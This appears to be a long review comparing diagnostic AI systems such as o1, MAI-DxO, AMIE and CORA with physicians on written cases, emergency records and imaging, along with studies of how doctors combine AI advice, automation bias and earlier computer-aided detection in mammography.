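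A hospital can start monitoring an AI sooner if it tracks the images instead of the diagnoses. Software can raise an alert when the scans change, or when the share that the AI flags suddenly rises. Kore and colleagues (2024) tested such methods on chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. They found that tracking a model's accuracy alone was a poor way to detect changes in the images, and that detecting a change depended heavily on the number of X-rays. These alerts can't show whether the AI is making more mistakes. To find that out, the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses, and a missed cancer may take years to be discovered.

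## Language models and physicians on written cases

In tests on written cases, which describe a patient's history and findings, recent language models have beaten physicians by much wider margins than AI has on medical images. The margins are widest on very hard cases and against doctors who could not look anything up.

### Why published case conferences became the standard test

At a clinicopathological conference, an experienced doctor reasons through a real patient's case without knowing the outcome, and a colleague then reveals the diagnosis. *The New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) has published such conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital for about a century. Each report contains detailed findings and an established diagnosis, so researchers can turn it into a test simply by removing the diagnosis. New cases appear regularly, so researchers can also test a model on cases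 published after its training ended.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of testing diagnostic computers on difficult cases to a proposal by Ledley and Lusted in *Science* in 1959. Developers have since used the NEJM cases to test programs based on probability or written rules, as well as symptom checkers. For decades the programs did so badly that researchers had little reason to compare them with doctors.

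Physicians often grade a model's differential diagnosis on the Bond scale, which has no score of 1:

- 5: the list contains the exact diagnosis
- 4: it contains something very close
- 3: it contains something related that might have helped
- 2: it contains something related that would probably not have helped
- 0: nothing on the list is close

A model's score on the same answers can change greatly depending on what counts as a success. On 143 NEJM cases from 2021 to 2024, the model that Brodeur and colleagues tested put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and somewhere on its list in 78.3%. Counting merely helpful suggestions as well raises the figure to 97.9%. Wrong diagnoses on the list don't lower any of these percentages, although in practice each could lead to an unnecessary test.

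### Five experiments with o1-preview

The model was OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering. Brodeur and colleagues tested it on five sets of written cases and took most of the doctors' results from earlier studies that had used the same cases. The table leaves out doctors who had a language model to help them.

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
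| Diagnose NEJM conference cases | 143 | 78.3% with the answer on the list | Less accurate on a shared subset of 101 |
| Write out the reasoning on teaching cases | 20 | Perfect score on 78 of 80 answers | 28 of 80 (fully trained), 16 of 72 (in training) |
| Choose the next steps in a patient's care | 5 | Median score 89% | Median score 34% |
| Diagnose unpublished cases | 6 | Median score 97% | Median score 74% |
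| Estimate the probability of disease | 5 | Slightly better than the older GPT-4 | Far more varied than either model |

The model also had to choose the next test in the NEJM cases. Its choice was correct in 87.5% of 136 cases, judged by what the patient's own doctors had done, and unhelpful in 1.5%.

The results on the teaching cases are less impressive than they look because the scale measures how well someone documents their reasoning. This gives a model that writes a full explanation every time an advantage over a doctor who writes brief notes. A more important measure for safety was the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that made it onto the list. These are dangerous conditions that a doctor has to consider even when they are unlikely. The model included a median of 92% of them, not significantly better than the doctors or GPT-4.

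The gap was widest in choosing the next steps in care. This result conflicts with the view that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options, but it comes from five cases and a scoring guide that experts had agreed on. Such guides award points for each appropriate step, so thorough answers tend to score higher. The scores can't fully reflect the quality of a choice that depends on what a particular patient wants or can tolerate.

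In diagnosing six unpublished cases, the model had an estimated lead of 20.2 percentage points over doctors with ordinary resources, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. There were too few cases to show which was better at diagnosing them.

In the probability experiment, 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. Many clinicians are bad at this calculation, which underlies the positive predictive value. The model was much better than the clinicians at estimating the chance of reduced blood flow to the heart after a test, but its advantage was less clear in the other cases.

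### The 76 emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They compared the full version of o1 and an older model, GPT-4o, with two fully trained specialists in internal medicine. Each model and doctor gave up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay, using only what the record contained at that point.

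Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked who had, one answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
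| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, it was ahead of the better physician by only two patients. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages. The graders gave the same score to only 54% of the answers, so the exact numbers are less certain than the general pattern.

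In the triage experiment, o1 and the physicians named possible diseases from the information recorded at triage. They did not have to decide how urgently a patient needed care. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors often have to decide on immediate treatment, and whether to admit someone, before they know the diagnosis.

The two physicians were also not treating these patients. Like the model, they worked from the record and could not see how ill a patient looked. The experiment is good evidence that o1 made better diagnoses from early emergency records than two internists did, but it does not show that o1 would have done better than the emergency doctors at the bedside.

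### The age of the models tested

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 that December. By the time *Science* published the results on 30 April 2026, OpenAI had replaced both models. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, had made the first results public in December 2024. The published title does not include the word "superhuman".

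This delay is common, because recruiting doctors, grading answers by hand and passing peer review take longer than developing a new model. Published results therefore usually understate what current models can do. Brodeur and colleagues expected newer models to do at least as well as o1. But a newer model does not improve at every task. For example, o1-preview showed no clear gain over GPT-4 on the cannot-miss diagnoses or the six unpublished cases. A hospital that wants to rely on a new model for a particular task still has to test it on that task.

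### How Microsoft's sequential test works

A model that receives a complete case never has to decide what to ask. The Microsoft system described at the start, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), faced a harder test. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025 into simulated consultations, which they call the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). Each case goes through the same steps:

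1. The doctor or AI reads a summary of two or three sentences. One example is a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever, failing lungs and an unusually high proportion of red blood cells.
2. They ask questions or order tests. A "gatekeeper", a language model that holds the full case, releases only the information requested. It refuses vague requests, so "blood work" is not enough.
3. They commit to one final diagnosis.
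4. A "judge", another language model, compares it with the published answer and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.
5. Software adds up the cost. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come mainly from the 2023 price list of a large US health system.

Doctors often order tests that the patient in the case never had. At first, the gatekeeper responded that the result was not available, but this hinted that the test was irrelevant, so Nori and colleagues had the gatekeeper invent a result that fitted the rest of the case. A panel of physicians checked 508 of its responses, real and invented, and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

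MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five roles. One role keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, and another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the work for errors.

In one case, a patient hospitalised for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, using the same model, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, then confirmed the answer with a blood test, for a total of $795.

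The table gives the preprint's main results. The AI figures cover all 304 cases, while the physicians' figures cover the 56 most recent.

| Doctor or system | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
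| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians, and reached diagnoses more cheaply. Both claims are correct, but they describe different versions of the system. The version with 85.5% accuracy cost more than twice as much per case as the physicians. The version that cost less than the physicians was 79.9% accurate, still four times their rate.

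Most of the accuracy came from the language model. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 added 29 percentage points. Adding the five roles to o3 raised accuracy by only about three points, which was not statistically significant. The roles helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 points. With o3, their main benefit was cutting the cost of testing by 40%.

Yesil's *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026) also attributes most of the performance in the later version of the study to the underlying models. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统*, 2026), the best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A hospital could therefore get much of the benefit on such cases from a good general-purpose model, though it might pay for more tests.

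### Two versions of the physicians' score

*Science* published the revised study on 22 October 2026. In it, physicians diagnosed 36.1% of the complex cases correctly, compared with about 20% in the preprint. The two figures come from different groups of physicians. The preprint tested 21 physicians in the US and Britain who had to work without search engines or other online sources, while those behind the 36.1% figure could consult textbooks and online references.

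| Version and cases | Could physicians use references? | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, complex cases | No | 19.9% | 79.9% to 85.5% |
| *Science*, complex cases | No | 22% | 83.2% |
| *Science*, complex cases | Yes | 36.1% | 83.2% |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the 22% figure, which is the right one to compare with the preprint's 19.9%. The two figures differ slightly, so the doctors, cases or grading must have changed at least slightly. The rise from 22% to 36.1% measures the value of references only if similar doctors read similar cases in both conditions.

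The AI's headline scores in the preprint cover 304 cases, while the physicians' scores cover 56 of them. This difference probably doesn't favour the AI, since Nori and colleagues report that AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set.

The *Science* version also adds 325 records of more typical emergency patients. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly and the physicians 46.8%. Its lead was about 34 percentage points, compared with 47 on the complex cases when the physicians had references, because the physicians did better on the typical cases while the AI's accuracy hardly changed.

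These records come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research collection from Beth Israel Deaconess, the same hospital that treated the 76 patients in Brodeur's study. Both emergency comparisons therefore reflect one hospital's patients and record-keeping. Image classifiers often become less accurate at a new hospital, and these results can't show whether language models do too.

### AMIE and the patient actors

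Researchers have tested Google's system, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), both on conventional written cases and in a format closer to a consultation. McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave it 302 NEJM cases and asked for ten possible diagnoses. AMIE's list included the correct diagnosis in 59.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for unaided clinicians. Because these clinicians scored low even with the full written case and ten attempts, the unusual format of Microsoft's test does not fully explain physicians' low scores there.

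Tu and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients in 159 scenarios. Each actor consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialist physicians who reviewed the consultations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including empathy.

The written format favoured AMIE because a language model is built for text, while most doctors are used to talking with patients in person or by phone, where they learn a great deal from tone of voice and appearance. Long written replies may also seem more caring than short ones. The actors knew their scripts, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or not think it worth mentioning. Google has since tested AMIE with real patients.

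### Rare diseases and tidy records

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the cases in SDBench are unusually difficult and include no healthy people or patients with harmless complaints, so the researchers could not measure specificity. A system would lose no points for never concluding that a complaint will pass on its own.

The emergency records partly address this objection, because they include common illnesses and the AI still did better than the physicians. But emergency patients are, on average, sicker than people who see a family doctor or ask a chatbot a question.

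A published case is also tidier than a medical record. Doctors wrote it up after they knew the answer, and they left out most of what turned out not to matter. Brodeur and colleagues accept that cleaned-up cases may overstate a model's performance, but point to their emergency experiment, which used unedited records. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, called this "the big conclusion for me" in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

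Even for an untidy record, a nurse or doctor has already chosen the questions, decided which answers mattered and written them down in medical language. Johri and colleagues (2025) tested models without that help by turning 2,000 written cases into conversations with a simulated patient. The models, including GPT-4, diagnosed less accurately when they had to collect the history themselves.

Newer models are probably better at this, since o3 did well on SDBench starting from only a few sentences about each case. But SDBench's gatekeeper answers in clinical language, and it never misunderstands a question or leaves out something embarrassing, as a patient might. In June 2026, researchers tested an AI agent called MIRA in simulated hospital records, which are also more realistic than a written summary but less realistic than a ward.

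Tests also differ in what they expect from a differential diagnosis. Rao and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks* that language models were weak at producing differentials, which seems to contradict Brodeur's results. They had found a similar weakness in 2023, when ChatGPT scored 76.9% for final diagnoses on 36 teaching cases but only 60.3% for the initial differential.

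The most likely explanation is the grading. On the Bond scale, a list gets the full score of 5 if it contains the right answer, even if it omits other conditions that a careful doctor would want to rule out. A test that requires the whole set of reasonable possibilities is much stricter. If a patient's chest pain turns out to be a strained muscle, a list that includes "muscle strain" would score 5 even if it left out heart attack, which would be a dangerous omission. A model's low score on the stricter test is also weak evidence that doctors are better, unless they take the same test.

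### Memorised answers and reworded questions

NEJM cases are behind a paywall, but a model's training data may still include them or discussions of them. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's performance on cases from before and after its training data ended. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

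This check is weaker than it sounds because the percentages imply that only about 34 of the 143 cases were from after the cut-off. With so few cases, the results are compatible with either no effect of memorization or a drop of more than 20 percentage points. The six unpublished cases are better protected because researchers had kept them private to prevent memorization, and the model's median score on them was 97%. The emergency records are also unlikely to have been in its training data.

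Nori and colleagues hid the 56 most recent cases from their developers until they had finished designing MAI-DxO. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. This is reasonable evidence that its lead in 2025 did not come from memorized cases. The same cases are weaker evidence against memorization in the *Science* version if the newer models were trained on more recent text.

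A model may also recognise the form of a question instead of working out the answer. Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 68 multiple-choice questions from medical examinations and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". Someone who understood the case should still be able to reject the wrong options. Accuracy fell by 9 to 38 percentage points across the six models tested, and it fell least for those that reason step by step.

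That is a good reason to distrust high exam marks, but it applies less directly to the NEJM tests, which have no answer options to recognise. SDBench also breaks up the published wording by giving the model the findings one at a time, in an order that depends on its questions. A more direct test would change a decisive detail in a case, such as a travel history or a laboratory value. If the model still gave the published diagnosis, it would be relying on memory.

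### AI judges and generalist doctors

In the preprint, the diagnoses were graded by o3, the same model used in the best versions of MAI-DxO. A model might give higher grades to answers written in its own style. To check this, Microsoft's own physicians graded 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with o3 on only five of the 112, and in four of those five they thought its grade was too strict. Errors that rare can't explain a gap of 60 percentage points. In Brodeur's experiments, physicians did the grading and the AI still did better, though the two projects are not fully independent because Microsoft's Eric Horvitz is an author of both.

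The choice of doctors is a more serious problem. Of the 21 physicians in the preprint, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. SDBench gave them no credit for referring a patient to a specialist. The researchers set no time limit but asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, while a real medical team might work on such a patient for days.

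Nori and colleagues say they banned search engines because the published answers are online and because some engines now add AI-written summaries. In the *Science* version, physicians with references scored 36.1%, which shows that the restriction mattered but that lifting it closed only a small part of the gap.

"Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" argues that no single doctor could master the full range of NEJM cases, which is why hospitals divide the work among specialists. It leaves open whether AI should compete with one physician or with a whole hospital team. The best of the 21 physicians scored 41%, and neither version of the study included a team of specialists. The comparison is therefore most relevant to places where a generalist has no specialist to refer patients to, such as a remote clinic, though such a clinic may also be unable to run many of the tests that MAI-DxO orders.

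## Experiments in which doctors diagnose with AI help

In experiments using written cases and archived images, where no patient's care depends on the answer, AI help often made doctors more accurate, but seldom more accurate than the AI by itself. In principle, the two together should be more accurate than either alone, because the doctor can correct the AI's mistakes and the AI can flag what the doctor has missed.

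### Trials with written cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran the trial that started much of the debate, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, they randomly assigned 50 US physicians to two groups. Both groups could use their normal references, such as UpToDate or Google, and one could also use GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six unpublished cases. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps.

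Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of 2 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%, well above that of the physicians who used it. That figure is less certain because it comes from only three attempts at six cases, and the scoring, like some of Brodeur's, favours full written answers.

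Goh's group later ran a similar trial on decisions about patient care (2025). *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than those without it, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

Three more recent trials also allow a comparison of doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone:

- Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, gave Goh's six cases to 70 clinicians. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, then compare its opinion with the clinician's and criticise each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other answered before seeing it and could then revise.
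- MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model system with European certification for medical use. In it, 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, worked on three cases of rheumatic disease.
- Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, which answers questions about skin disease and shows the guideline and textbook passages it used. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own.

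| Trial and measure | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, mean score | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Prof. Valmed, correct first diagnosis | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Chanda and colleagues, correct answers | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The 87.5% for CORA is calculated from the published counts of right and wrong answers. Doctors with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of the four trials, although the differences in Everett's trial were not statistically significant.

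The gain in Everett's trial is encouraging because GPT-4 by itself did no better there than in Goh's, so the improvement probably came from how the clinicians worked with it. But no group worked entirely without AI. The 75% is the second-opinion group's score before they saw the AI's answer, and they may have improved afterwards partly because they looked at the case twice. This objection does not apply to the group that saw the AI's opinion first. Clinicians who knew help was coming might also have put less effort into their first answers, but their 75% is almost the same as what Goh's physicians scored without AI.

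Prof. Valmed alone was no more accurate than doctors with their usual references, so it could do little to improve their accuracy. It did save time, as physicians who used it took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others. However, three cases are too few to judge a system. A system that always recognised one of the three diseases and never the other two would score exactly 33.3%.

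Another rheumatology trial, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), is an exception to the general pattern. Students with a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone. The students with the model spent 505 seconds on each case, compared with 287 in the control group. They may have done better than the model because they took the time to check its answers.

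### When it is better simply to follow the AI

Whether doctors improve on the AI's accuracy depends on what they do when they disagree with it. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a doctor alone is right in 74 and the AI alone in 90. If the doctor can't tell who is right when they disagree, and follows the AI in a random half of those cases, the doctor with AI help will be right in 82 cases on average, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone.

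| | Cases | Cases the doctor gets right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 70 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the doctor right | 4 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82 |

AI help improves the doctor's score from 74 to 82, but always following the AI would give 90. To beat the AI, the doctor has to satisfy this condition:

right answers kept when the AI is wrong > right answers rejected when the AI is right

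Here the doctor keeps two of the four right answers that the AI got wrong and rejects ten of the AI's 20 corrections. Even a doctor who kept all four would have to accept at least 17 corrections to beat the AI. Chanda's physicians also fell short. They kept 31 right answers when CORA was wrong but rejected 61 of CORA's right answers. If they had chosen correctly in every disagreement, they would have been right 94.0% of the time.

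The result can change if the doctor has information the AI lacks. Suppose 25 more patients have each told the doctor a decisive fact that is not in the record, such as a drug they take without a prescription. The AI diagnoses eight of them correctly. The doctor knows to disregard the AI in these cases and diagnoses 22 correctly. Across all 125 patients, the AI is right in 98 cases (78%) and the doctor with AI in 104 (83%), although the doctor handles the first 100 cases no better than before.

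Leaving the first 100 patients to the AI and the other 25 to the doctor would be even better, giving 112 correct diagnoses (90%). A large experiment with radiologists supported a similar conclusion.

### How radiologists weigh AI against their own judgement

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist read some X-rays with the AI's estimated probability of disease, some with the patient's history, some with both and some with neither. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the image. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

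The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4.0%. The researchers calculated that the best possible combination of a radiologist's opinion and the AI's estimate would have an AUC of 0.88, so both contained useful information that the radiologists failed to combine.

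Seeing the AI's estimates of the probability of disease moved the doctors' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. The help made the doctors more accurate when the AI's estimate was near zero and less accurate when it was intermediate. These effects roughly cancelled out.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people revise a probability:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

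The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is in someone with the disease than in someone without it. A person who combined this evidence correctly with their own opinion would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own opinion. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's output is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. The correct new estimate is 50%, but a radiologist using these weights would reach only about 30%.

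Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect". *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same tendency in another experiment, in which people gave weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

AI help sometimes did harm because radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Radiologists also gave the AI's estimate too little weight, but that error cannot explain the harm, since a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still gains something.

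### Double-counting the same evidence

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray triples the odds. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the estimate from 10% to 25%. If the AI then reports a higher risk because of the same shadow, the estimate should stay at 25%, because the radiologist has already counted that evidence. A radiologist who counts it again will triple the odds again and reach 50%.

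Double-counting can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have this disease, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of it. If the radiologist has seen a shadow so striking that the AI would normally give 80%, the 30% is a reason to be less worried. A radiologist who treats it as a separate warning, because it is higher than 10%, will become more worried instead. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a radiologist who made this error would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, AI help did increase the average error.

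Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out the consequences mathematically. In their model, the benefit of AI help is the value of what it adds to the doctor's knowledge, minus the harm from combining the two badly. The outcome for a doctor who double-counts depends on how much of the AI's information the doctor already has:

- With little overlap, AI help is useful even if the AI is weak.
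- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the doctor worse and a stronger one makes the doctor better.
- With heavy overlap, the doctor with AI is never the best choice. The doctor should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone.

In all three situations, once the AI is accurate enough, it does better alone than with a doctor, unless doctors learn to use it better. This result comes from a simplified model, but it suggests that an AI that repeats what a doctor can already see is less useful than one that draws on different evidence.

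Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out whether the AI, a radiologist or both should read each X-ray, given the errors each would make and the cost of a radiologist's time. For one common finding, they concluded that either the AI or the radiologist should usually decide alone. If missing a disease is harmful enough, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with AI help.

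Individual results varied widely around these averages. About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with AI, and neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit.

### Which readers gain most

Experience did seem to matter in a reader study of mammograms in Singapore. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, asked 17 radiologists to read images from 500 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it after a month's break.

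| Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Time saved per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 junior trainees | 56.9% | 61.6% | 19.7 seconds |
| 4 senior trainees | 55.4% | 64.1% | 8.1 seconds |
| 4 consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% | 10.4 seconds |

The senior trainees gained the most sensitivity and the junior trainees saved the most time. Specificity stayed at about 95% to 97% in every group. The consultants' gain could be due to chance, and no group's AUC rose significantly. Some of the time saved may come from practice, because the reading with AI always came after the reading without it.

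The study's counts of disagreements, which appear to come from the readings with AI, help explain why trainees have more to gain. The AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior trainees but only 55% of those with consultants, so consultants have better grounds for overruling it. Always following the AI would have raised accuracy to about 85%, from 78.9% for the juniors and 83.9% for the consultants.

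Lee and colleagues' study of childhood intussusception, in which the bowel folds into itself, is a more extreme case of doctors rejecting good advice. The AI alone caught 81.7% of cases, while the three radiologists caught 49.7% without AI and 47.6% with it. However, the radiologists correctly cleared 93.0% of the children without the condition when they used AI, compared with 77.1% when they didn't and 81.7% for the AI alone. They seem to have accepted the AI's result when it found no intussusception, but not when it found one.

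Among the 158 children tested, the AI alone would have found about 17 more cases than the average radiologist with AI, and sent about 12 more children without the condition for an ultrasound scan. Finding those cases is probably worth the extra scans, because the bowel can lose its blood supply if diagnosis is delayed. But three readers are too few to show how radiologists in general would respond, and most of the gain in specificity came from one first-year trainee, whose specificity rose from 55.0% to 92.7%.

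### Automation bias

Doctors can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this by planting errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, with 82.3% and 45.5% correct.

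Wrong advice from people may mislead doctors too. The same paper describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues labelled some human-written advice as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

Training in AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested physicians who could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and the group assigned the suggestions with errors scored significantly lower on diagnosis.

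Showing physicians the sources behind an AI's wrong answer can make them more likely to accept it. When CORA was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 cases if none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease without establishing the answer. Physicians were also more likely to accept a correct answer from CORA in place of their own wrong one if a source seemed to support it (76.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% if none did). The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not test CORA without sources, so the apparent effect of the sources is uncertain.

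The same physicians therefore made both kinds of error. Overall, they accepted 64.3% of CORA's useful corrections and resisted 64.6% of its harmful ones. Telling them to trust AI more would probably make them accept more of both. They need a way to recognise which answers are wrong, and their own confidence may be a poor guide. In the Prof. Valmed trial, physicians using the system were right 33% of the time but reported an average confidence of 57%.

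Seeing a doctor's diagnoses can also make an AI more likely to repeat them. In a sample of Everett's cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI answered first, and 48% of the time when it had already received the clinician's answer, even though it was instructed to disregard that answer. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the doctor's diagnoses from the AI.

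### Whether the doctors or the tools are the problem

One interpretation of these experiments is that doctors make AI's diagnoses less accurate. They reject many correct answers, and in several studies they would have done better by copying the AI. On this view, having a doctor check every answer is partly a waste of time, and hospitals should let AI handle some cases alone. The argument becomes stronger as models improve, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes for a doctor to correct. The systems in these experiments were well behind the best available by late 2026.

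The other interpretation is that poor interfaces and a lack of training limited the doctors. Goh and colleagues suggested that their physicians did not know how to question GPT-4 well. The researchers had refined their own prompt and pasted in the whole case, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used a model like it once or never. Everett's clinicians received a demonstration and a structured way of working, and came much closer to the AI's score. They were also more used to AI, so the new design may not explain all of the difference.

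There is good evidence that better design can help doctors use an accurate AI's advice, but the clinicians in Everett's study still did not beat the AI alone. Training also has limits. The radiologists in Agarwal's study reviewed 50 example cases with the AI's output before they began, but still gave the AI's output too little weight.

Both interpretations depend on experiments that leave doctors little to add. In a written case, the AI receives everything the doctor does, and neither can examine the patient or ask another question. Agarwal's experiment is closer to practice because some radiologists had the patient's history, which the AI lacked, and it made them more accurate. These experiments also can't show whether doctors lose skill after years of relying on AI. A fairer test of what doctors contribute would let them see the patient while the AI works from the record.

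## Trials and routine use with real patients

In a clinic or screening programme, doctors read AI's output under time pressure, most of the people they screen are healthy, and mistakes affect patients' care. The strongest evidence from these settings comes from breast screening. Researchers in that field have reason to be careful, because an earlier generation of software did well in reader studies but less well than expected in practice.

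### The precedent of computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The FDA approved the first product in 1998, after promising results on selected mammograms. In a 2003 reader study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 past screening mammograms originally judged negative. Thirty-one came from women who developed cancer before their next screen. CAD raised the radiologists' sensitivity from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of healthy women they would have recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%.

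Two large American studies then examined CAD in ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared results at seven mammography centres before and after the centres adopted CAD. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it.

| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
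|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

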